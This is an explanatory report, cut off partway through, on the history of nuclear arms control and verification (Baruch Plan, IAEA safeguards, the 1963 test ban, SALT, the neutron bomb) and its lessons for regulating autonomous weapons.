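# Nuclear Arms Control, the Neutron Bomb and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons

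## Nuclear limits and autonomous weapons: what is being compared

Arms control is agreed or mutual restraint on developing, making, holding, deploying or using a weapon. Its longest and most technical record is with nuclear weapons. Since 1946 governments have negotiated over who may have nuclear weapons, how many, with what range and where, and from the late 1980s American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile bases. Autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are a much newer subject. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

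Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that states have restrained terrible weapons before and can do so again. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) lists such cases and argues that existing law offers "ample precedent" for each element of a new treaty. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2016 that past disarmament shows that a prohibition is achievable. Much of this precedent comes from landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, not nuclear weapons. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war.

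*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at restraint from antiquity onwards and finds that most successful bans were on weapons that were not very effective. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because they are extremely effective, yet the great powers partly limited them for a time. If autonomous weapons turn out to be as useful as their developers hope, nuclear history is a closer guide to regulating them than the bans on less effective weapons.

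No treaty has banned the neutron bomb, a small thermonuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast than a fission weapon of equal yield. The Soviet Union drafted a treaty to ban it, but the treaty was never adopted. *The Neutron Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017) recounts that the United States deferred production in 1978, decided in 1981 to build the warheads and store them on US soil, and scrapped them after the Cold War along with its other land-based short-range nuclear weapons. The neutron bomb is therefore a poor precedent for a prohibition.

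### Warheads, delivery vehicles and stockpiles

A nuclear warhead is the explosive device, and the delivery vehicle is the missile, aircraft or artillery shell that carries it. One missile may carry several warheads, a warhead may be stored far from any missile, and many missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional charge. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the inside of a storage vault. Negotiators worried about warheads have therefore often limited delivery vehicles instead. Scharre and Lamberth cite Cold War treaties that restricted whole classes of missiles because a rule against only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify.

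A state's stockpile is all the warheads in its military custody, deployed or stored, except those retired and awaiting dismantlement. A government can withdraw a weapon from the front without shrinking its stockpile, and a limit on deployed warheads does not cover stored ones. The American neutron warheads of the 1980s were part of the stockpile, although no American unit in Europe ever received one.

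Strategic weapons are those that can reach the other side's homeland, namely intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Short-range weapons, also called tactical or battlefield weapons, are for use against armies in the field. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American Lance missile could carry a one-kiloton warhead 75 miles, and the Army's eight-inch howitzers could fire a one-kiloton shell a little over 20 miles. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded 15 kilotons. At the peak, in the 1960s, the United States kept 7,000 short-range nuclear weapons in Europe alone. The distinction between the two types depends partly on where a weapon is based, since the Soviet Union saw an American missile in West Germany as strategic if it could reach Soviet cities.

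The distinction matters because the treaties that capped American and Russian warheads covered only strategic ones. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service, which prepares studies for the US Congress, could only estimate that Russia had between 1,000 and 6,000 short-range warheads. The range was so wide because Russia did not have to declare these warheads or open them to inspection.

### The forms restraint can take

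Scharre and Lamberth sort arms control by the stage of a weapon's life at which it applies. Non-proliferation comes earliest and aims to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons but agree to negotiate towards disarmament.

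A ban on a class of weapon eliminates that kind of weapon. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A numerical limit leaves the weapon lawful but caps how many each side may have. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

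A restriction on use limits when a state may use its weapons without limiting the arsenal itself. China, for example, has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further, and Human Rights Watch cites it as a model because its parties renounce possession and the threat of use as well as use. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

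States also restrain themselves without signing an agreement. In a parallel pledge, each government announces its own step and expects the other to match it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide, and the Soviet Union announced withdrawals of its own the next month. These pledges and further ones in 1992 are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. In tacit restraint, neither side announces anything, but each holds back and continues to do so as it sees the other doing the same. The clearest nuclear example is that no government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although the nuclear powers have accepted no general treaty against doing so.

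Scharre and Lamberth give a different example of tacit restraint, the American and Soviet decision not to pursue neutron bombs, and an article in The Cipher Brief also lists neutron bombs among the weapons that militaries have forgone without a treaty. The example is weak because the restraint was public and brief, and the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing. President Carter publicly announced that he was deferring production. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then said publicly that his country would not begin production either, and proposed a joint ban. Carter declined, saying that the Soviet Union had no use for the weapon because nobody was threatening it with huge tank armies. Three years later the United States decided to produce it.

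Scharre and Lamberth think the legal form of a limit matters very little. States broke binding treaties on gas and on bombing cities in the two world wars, but have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, formed in 1985, through which governments coordinate export controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to a limit because they fear the other side will retaliate in kind. If this is right, the argument in Geneva over a binding text may matter less than both camps suppose.

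Scharre and Lamberth also find that complicated arms control rules usually fail. The nuclear treaties had very complicated rules but held up, they suggest, because only two parties had to agree and because the rules governed what each held in peacetime. Those treaties may be hard to copy for autonomous weapons, since many more parties would have to agree and a good part of the rules would concern conduct in battle.

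### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how this works. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection. The weapon compares these readings with a stored "target profile", a generalised description of, for example, a type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. According to the ICRC (2026), the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

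A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, because its pressure plate is a sensor and its target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off. The ICRC excludes weapons that merely navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen. It also excludes computer systems that advise a human commander.

The Pentagon's definition, in its Directive 3000.09, is nearly identical. The text quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) expressly includes weapons that a human operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service notes that states have nevertheless not agreed on an international definition. The American categories depend on the human operator's role, regardless of how advanced the machine is. Writers on the subject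 describe that role in terms of a loop. A person "in the loop" picks each target, and the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous. A person "on the loop" watches and can intervene. When the person is "out of the loop", nobody picks the weapon's targets or supervises it.

A ship's automatic missile defence clearly meets the definition. The American Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021) says that it autonomously searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses the kill. The Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. An anti-ship missile may be seconds from impact when the gun opens fire, and *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that its makers wanted responses faster than human reactions. Few people campaign against it. It shoots mostly at missiles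 and aircraft, and according to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised in real time by a human, mostly in places without civilians.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. It is semi-autonomous if an operator watches the video and chooses the target, and autonomous if it matches sensor data to a target profile and dives on its own. The ICRC therefore counts only "certain" loitering munitions as autonomous weapons.

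The hardest of the familiar cases is the attack drone that loses its radio link, usually because of jamming, and finishes the attack anyway. If the operator had marked a particular truck before the link failed, and the drone's camera tracks that truck until impact, then a person chose the target. The drone resembles a "fire and forget" missile, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) classes as semi-autonomous. If the drone instead loses the truck behind some trees and picks another that looks like it, it becomes an autonomous weapon, though perhaps only for a few seconds. An earlier version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, after losing communications, the weapon would not engage targets that no authorised operator had selected. Yet the Congressional Research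 Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that severed communications are also a main reason for wanting autonomy, and that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

The drone's airframe is the same either way, and the difference is in its software. Phalanx is a documented example of the same hardware working in both modes. A U.S. Navy fact file online in 2004 describes the Block 1B version of the gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft but "man-in-the-loop" against small boats and helicopters. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, mentions control stations where operators identify a target by eye before the gun engages it. An observer on another ship could count the guns but could not tell from that who approves the shots, whereas counting missile silos provides most of the information needed to check a limit on silos.

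The definition is also wider than what most campaigners want to ban. Human Rights Watch proposes a duty to keep "meaningful human control" over every weapon that selects and engages targets, but would ban only those that by their nature cannot be controlled this way or that use sensor data such as weight or heat to target people. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard for how far a person must understand, decide on and be able to stop a use of force. Under such a treaty, Phalanx would probably remain legal, and compliance would depend heavily on how an army operates its equipment.

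### What verification has to achieve

Verification means gathering evidence about a party's conduct and judging whether the party is keeping the agreement. States gather some of this evidence from a distance with their own satellites, radars and seismographs, which the treaties call national technical means. Other evidence comes from on-site inspections, in which inspectors from the other party or an agency visit a declared or suspected site.

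Verification has to detect any breach large enough to matter. With a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads per side, twenty hidden ones would make no difference, but several hundred might. If both sides had agreed to have none, twenty hidden warheads would be a decisive advantage. Deep cuts and total bans therefore need much finer checking than high ceilings do.

The evidence also has to arrive in time for the other parties to respond. Breaking a limit before they can respond is called breakout. New missiles and enrichment plants take months or years to build, so inspectors who come a few times a year have a fair chance of finding them in time. Software changes much faster, and a state could pass an inspection, then install a forbidden update across its whole fleet after the inspectors had left. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that inspections will remain a "weak solution" for military AI until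 someone solves this problem.

Finally, verification must not reveal more secrets than the parties will accept. An inspector with enough access to confirm that a weapon is lawful may also learn how to defeat it. This aim conflicts with the others, because more frequent and intrusive inspections detect more violations sooner but also expose more secrets. Some agreements, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, have managed without formal inspection, but the Protocol banned an act that its victims could hardly miss.

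### Timeline

- **1946:** The United States proposes international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. Washington and Moscow fail to agree on it.
- **1968:** The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature.
- **1972:** The United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and limit missile defences.
- **1978:** Carter defers production of the neutron bomb. President Reagan orders it in 1981, for storage in the United States.
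- **1987:** The INF Treaty eliminates a whole class of missiles and opens bases to inspectors.
- **1991–1992:** Washington and Moscow announce the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.
- **2003:** The United States destroys its last nuclear artillery shell, a W79, the type designed as a neutron weapon.
- **2010:** The United States and Russia sign New START.
- **2013:** The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots begins to press states for action. Formal CCW talks follow in 2017, by the account of Human Rights Watch.
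- **2019:** The INF Treaty ends after the United States withdraws.
- **5 February 2026:** New START expires, and no treaty any longer limits US and Russian nuclear forces.
- **21 November 2026:** CCW states agree to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028.

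## Early limits, checked mostly from a distance, 1946 to 1979

The first attempt at nuclear arms control was also the most ambitious. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states, and a panel of American consultants, guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, began drafting a plan for it. The panel proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants everywhere, instead of relying on inspectors to police plants run by national governments. Most of the steps in producing nuclear power are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator meant to do with the uranium. Under international ownership, any government running a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

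President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch kept most of the consultants' plan but made one major change. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the Baruch Plan, presented on 14 June 1946, once the authority was in place, all bomb-making would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of.

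Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, he wanted states first to sign a convention outlawing atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months, with a system of supervision to follow. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's schedule would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its nuclear industry while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to scrap the only atomic bombs in the world in return for a promise it could not check. The United States was also sending its soldiers home quickly and regarded the bomb as its counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

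The commission's scientists found no reason to believe that effective control was technologically impossible. Moscow did not reject inspection outright, either. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to documents from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given the bomb up. The American side, according to the Department of Energy, never considered concessions on the stages it had proposed. A better sequence of stages would probably not have saved the plan.

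On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. The talks stopped in November 1949. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal, which Time magazine describes as aerial surveillance of all military installations, also failed to get observers over Soviet territory.

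### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The idea of controlling nuclear material outlasted the Baruch Plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, audits nuclear plants but does not own them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the agency and let its inspectors check the declaration. These checks are called safeguards.

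*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspections work. A state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and supplies the floor plans of its plants. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send samples to laboratories. They put tamper-indicating seals on stored material and install cameras. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nobody has touched the containers, the last measurement still holds and the inspectors can come less often.

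Inspectors also check the plant's books. They take what the plant held at the last inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they now find. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships 880. If the inspectors find 117 kilograms instead of the expected 120, either someone has taken three kilograms or the measurements are slightly off. Plants that handle powders and liquids always have some measurement error, and an error of one per cent on the 900 kilograms received would be nine kilograms, three times the difference the inspectors found.

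The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device ...". For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so 9 kilograms is a worrying amount. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 per cent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

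The significant quantity determines how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect. How soon they must detect it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of plutonium metal far more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

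A state that wants to cheat can falsify its records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during an inspection. It can also remove a little at a time and hope the loss falls within the measurement error. The IAEA's thresholds are open to dispute too, and its 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium is partly a budget decision. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that number, and its member states already give it too little money.

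Nuclear safeguards are possible because inspectors can track the material a bomb requires. Baker explains that obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling it. Both substances are also fairly rare and emit radiation that instruments can detect. An inspector who can account for the material can therefore learn a good deal about whether a bomb is possible without seeing a weapon. Autonomous weapons have no obvious equivalent. A target-recognition program has no weight, and copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

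Even with uranium, the accounts covered only what a state declared. Iraq accepted inspections of its declared plants while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and the agency learned its extent only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Baker, Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. Inspectors could find the books at the declared plants perfectly balanced and still have no warning of a secret programme, because the agency had designed its system around those plants.

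In 1993 the IAEA began work on a remedy, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to many more places, in some circumstances almost anywhere on its territory. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of nuclear material that the state's declarations do not explain. To know where to look, they still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which are free to withhold them. Baker finds no known major failure where the protocol is in force, which is encouraging, though there could be failures that nobody has discovered.

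### Why the 1963 test ban left out underground tests

Safeguards applied to countries that had promised not to build bombs. The superpowers would not let anyone audit the material in their own weapons, so limits on those weapons had to rest on other evidence, such as the signals from nuclear tests. A test in the air gives off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and sound from a test in the ocean travels a long way through the water. Scientists from East and West agreed on this with little difficulty when they met in Geneva in July 1958. But a deep underground test keeps its debris in the ground, and the only signal detectable abroad is a tremor that may look like an earthquake.

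The scientists had data from only one contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons in 1957, and one accepted way of telling a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the first movement of the ground should be upwards at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should be upwards at some stations and downwards at others. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the dispute, notes that the method proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

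The number of stations a treaty needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The British suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That left between 20 and 100 unexplained tremors a year that might need on-site inspection. Both sides accepted the British network.

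The agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 the American negotiators reported new tests in Nevada, which suggested that the network would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Then Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

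In 1960 the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that produced a tremor of magnitude 4.75 or more, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The two sides then argued mainly over how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Test Bans*, a 1985 study by the U.S. National Academies, the United States wanted 12 to 20 visits in 1961 and the Soviet Union offered three. Kennedy eventually came down to seven, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to suggest it. They also failed to agree on the number of unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Khrushchev would accept three. The Americans had asked for eight to ten, though Richards and Zavales report that seven might have satisfied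 them.

Meanwhile both sides had stopped testing in late 1958 without any agreed means of verification. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days. After this breakout, the United States managed a small underground test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Its laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable during the pause, in case it looked like preparation.

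In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, saying the West would use them for spying, and accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators finished the text in ten days. It contained no inspection system, because each side was confident that its national technical means could detect violations. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but underground testing remained legal and weapons development continued. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

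The technical case for leaving out underground tests later turned out to be much weaker than it had looked. Richards and Zavales estimated that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion was really about zero a year. Seismologists had found a better way to tell the two apart, because explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose deeper waves are equally strong. The difference averaged more than sixfold in data from Nevada. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963.

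Part of the error came from converting magnitude into explosive yield. Romney apparently used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base ten. At magnitude 4.75 this gives 19 kilotons. Later measurements for the Nevada test site gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, which puts the same tremor at about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet site, where the rock transmits the shock more efficiently, the formula was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, which gives only 2.5 kilotons. Without either government knowing it, the American proposal of 1960 would have restricted Soviet tests there about four times as tightly as American tests in Nevada.

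Better seismology might not have been enough to produce a complete ban. The American weapons laboratories wanted to go on testing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made a large underground programme a condition of supporting even the partial treaty. Richards and Zavales observe that scientists can estimate the smallest explosion a network will detect, but that whether this is good enough is a political question. Opponents of a ban could always object that a slightly smaller test would go unidentified.

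### SALT I and the promise not to hide

The first agreement on the missiles themselves also set limits on things that outsiders could observe. By the early 1970s both superpowers had photographic satellites. A missile silo is a large hole with roads and fences around it, and a satellite will pass over it many times during its construction. Submarines are harder to find at sea, but they are built in known shipyards and their launch tubes can be counted from above.

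The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The Interim Agreement froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles but let each side add submarine missile tubes, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers. The figures below come from the agreement's protocol and from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

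| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

All of these numbers refer to launchers. The agreement did not limit warheads or the missiles themselves, so a state could keep spare missiles in a warehouse. The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributes this choice partly to what the two sides could monitor. Neither government would let foreign inspectors open a missile to count the warheads inside.

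Satellites can't count silos that are covered up, so Article V, in the text that the National Academies reprint, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. This was a change from twelve years earlier, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting collapsed over it. The two governments also set up a Standing Consultative Commission in which either side could raise doubts about compliance.

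The promise did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The American delegation stated for the record that it attached particular importance to Article V while submarines were being fitted out. Missiles on trucks were another problem, because a truck photographed by satellite one day might be gone the next. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles but dropped the demand to complete the agreement. It then declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but this declaration did not bind the Soviet Union.

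### The gap for multiple warheads

The most important omission was multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. A silo containing a missile with three warheads can look exactly like a silo containing a missile with one. Since the Interim Agreement allowed each side to modernise and replace its missiles, either could add warheads without building new launchers.

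The United States was already doing this. Its main land-based missile was the Minuteman, and the newest version, the Minuteman III, carried three warheads. Replacing 550 of 1,000 single-warhead Minutemen with Minuteman IIIs raises the total from 1,000 warheads to 2,100 (450 × 1 + 550 × 3) without changing the number of launchers, which the treaty limited. The American government's *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) gave almost the same figures, an increase from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100, and added that there were no plans for more land-based launchers.

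This also explains why the United States accepted a ceiling under which the Soviet Union had many more launchers. During the talks the Soviet Union was adding about 200 intercontinental missiles a year, according to *SALT 1*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, while American launcher numbers had not risen since 1967. A freeze therefore stopped the Soviet programme without affecting the American one. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, likewise attributes the unequal ceilings to the American lead in technology, including the larger number of warheads. Verification was a real reason for counting only launchers, but doing so also suited the United States, because its lead in warheads and other technology went uncounted.

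The advantage could not last, because Soviet missiles were often larger and could eventually carry more warheads each. If the Soviet Union had put six-warhead missiles in half of its 1,618 silos, it would have had 809 × 6 + 809 × 1 = 5,663 warheads in them, three and a half times as many as before. Multiple warheads would also have made a first strike more tempting. An attacker with single-warhead missiles must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, while one six-warhead missile could threaten three silos, even with two warheads aimed at each for reliability.

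When Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford met at Vladivostok in 1974, they tried to close part of the gap. The terms allowed each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be systems with multiple warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). These ceilings were still very high. If each of the 1,320 carried three warheads and each of the other 1,080 counted as one, a side could have 5,040 warheads. With ten warheads on each of the 1,320, it could have 14,280.

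The new limit also required a way to tell from outside which launchers held multiple-warhead missiles. The second agreement, SALT II, used a counting rule, which sets how many weapons each observable object is taken to represent. The rule was based on flight tests, because a state has to test a missile before it can rely on it, and the other side's radars can watch how many objects the missile releases. If a state had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, even if some of the missiles in the silos carried only one. SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each type and banned the encryption of test signals where this would impede verification.

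The rule deliberately overcounted, but it spared both sides from having to prove what was inside a particular silo and stopped them from claiming that a dangerous missile was a harmless one that looked the same. The rule depended on missile tests in the open sky, whereas a developer can test much of an autonomous weapon's software indoors on a computer.

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Each government still said it would respect the treaty's main limits as long as the other did.

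## The neutron bomb from design to storage, 1958 to 1984

The SALT agreements covered long-range weapons but not the thousands of short-range American warheads in Europe. By the mid-1970s many of these warheads were old, and one of the proposed replacements, the neutron bomb, caused intense political controversy in the United States and Europe.

Samuel Cohen, a RAND physicist who advised the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, proposed the neutron bomb in 1958. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he always claimed to have worked out the idea in 15 or 20 minutes with a slide rule. The laboratory tested a device successfully in 1962, but the Pentagon did not want to pay to replace its existing battlefield weapons. The first neutron warheads to enter service went on Sprint, a missile for shooting down incoming nuclear warheads, and the army retired them in 1975 after a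 few months. Newspapers presented the weapon as new in 1977, almost twenty years after Cohen proposed it.

In 1976 the Pentagon asked for two more types, the W70-3 for the Lance missile and the W79 for the army's eight-inch howitzers. President Ford signed the funding request that November, two months before he left office.

### What a one-kiloton burst does

Every nuclear explosion produces blast, heat and radiation. In a small fission weapon, about half of the energy goes into blast and 35 per cent into heat. Only 5 per cent goes into prompt radiation, the neutrons and gamma rays released in the first moments. The other 10 per cent is released later as radioactivity, mostly in fallout. A common estimate for a neutron weapon is 30 to 40 per cent blast, 20 to 25 per cent heat, 30 to 45 per cent prompt radiation and 5 per cent lingering radioactivity.

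*The Neutron Warhead*, Vardamis's 1978 article in the US Army War College's journal, gives a much higher figure for prompt radiation, about 80 per cent. This is roughly the share for fusion alone, but a neutron weapon also needs a fission explosion to set off the fusion. If fission and fusion each supplied half of the energy, prompt radiation would make up 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 5 = 42.5 per cent, which is within the range of the lower estimate.

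Neutrons pass through armour that protects a tank crew from blast and heat. Vardamis writes that a one-kiloton neutron warhead gives about 8,000 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use, to exposed people within half a mile. Anyone who receives that much collapses within minutes and dies in a day or two. A Soviet tank would have given its crew almost no protection from the radiation. The dose falls quickly with distance, and at around 600 rads about half of the victims would die over several weeks.

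The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978) reprints Cohen's estimates of how far these effects reach. The blast figures below are for a pressure of 3 pounds per square inch above normal, which severely damages ordinary houses. Distances are in feet from the point directly under the explosion.

| Height of burst and effect | 1-kiloton neutron | 1-kiloton fission | 10-kiloton fission |
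|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet: 8,000 rads | 2,500 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| 500 feet: 650 rads | 4,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 500 feet: house damage | 2,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,500 feet: 8,000 rads | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 1,500 feet: 650 rads | 4,000 | 1,900 | 4,000 |
| 1,500 feet: house damage | 1,500 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 3,000 feet: 8,000 rads | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 feet: 650 rads | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 |
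| 3,000 feet: house damage | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Radiation from a one-kiloton neutron weapon reaches as far as that from a ten-kiloton fission weapon, but the neutron weapon does much less damage to buildings. American diplomats said in 1978 that it would reduce the damage to nearby civilians and their surroundings by 90 per cent. On Cohen's figures, it reduces the area in which houses are damaged by 95 per cent for a burst at 1,500 feet, since (1,500/7,000)² is about 0.05, but by only 75 per cent at 500 feet. These reductions also depend on comparing it with a fission weapon of ten times the yield. Compared with one of equal yield, the neutron weapon reduces the damaged area by about 45 per cent at 1,500 feet and 30 per cent at 500 feet.

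A neutron bomb can also destroy buildings, so its popular description as a weapon that kills people and leaves buildings standing is only partly true. When it explodes at 500 feet, it wrecks houses out to the same distance at which people collapse within minutes. The description fits best when the bomb explodes at 3,000 feet, because the blast spares most houses, but the area where people collapse within minutes is then much smaller. Dangerous radiation reaches farther than the blast damage, and in the area between the two limits many people would die in houses that survived. Shelter would save some people there, since thick concrete walls cut the neutron dose to about a tenth and a basement can cut it further.

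The weapon produces little fallout if it explodes high enough to keep the fireball off the ground, and troops could enter the area within hours. But neutrons make some materials, such as galvanised steel, radioactive. In *Neutron Bomb*, Biddle drew on interviews with army officers and concluded that the weapon was an instrument of mass destruction like any other nuclear weapon. General Niles Fulwyler, who headed the army's policy office for tactical nuclear weapons, complained to Biddle that people thought it was something drastically new.

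### The case for the weapon and the case against

NATO planners worried about the Warsaw Pact's tanks. The Soviet-led alliance had 20,500 main battle tanks in Central Europe in 1978 and NATO had 7,000, according to *Newsweek* figures cited by the Heritage Foundation. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if its conventional forces could not hold, and most of the fighting would take place in West Germany, which had more than 650 people per square mile.

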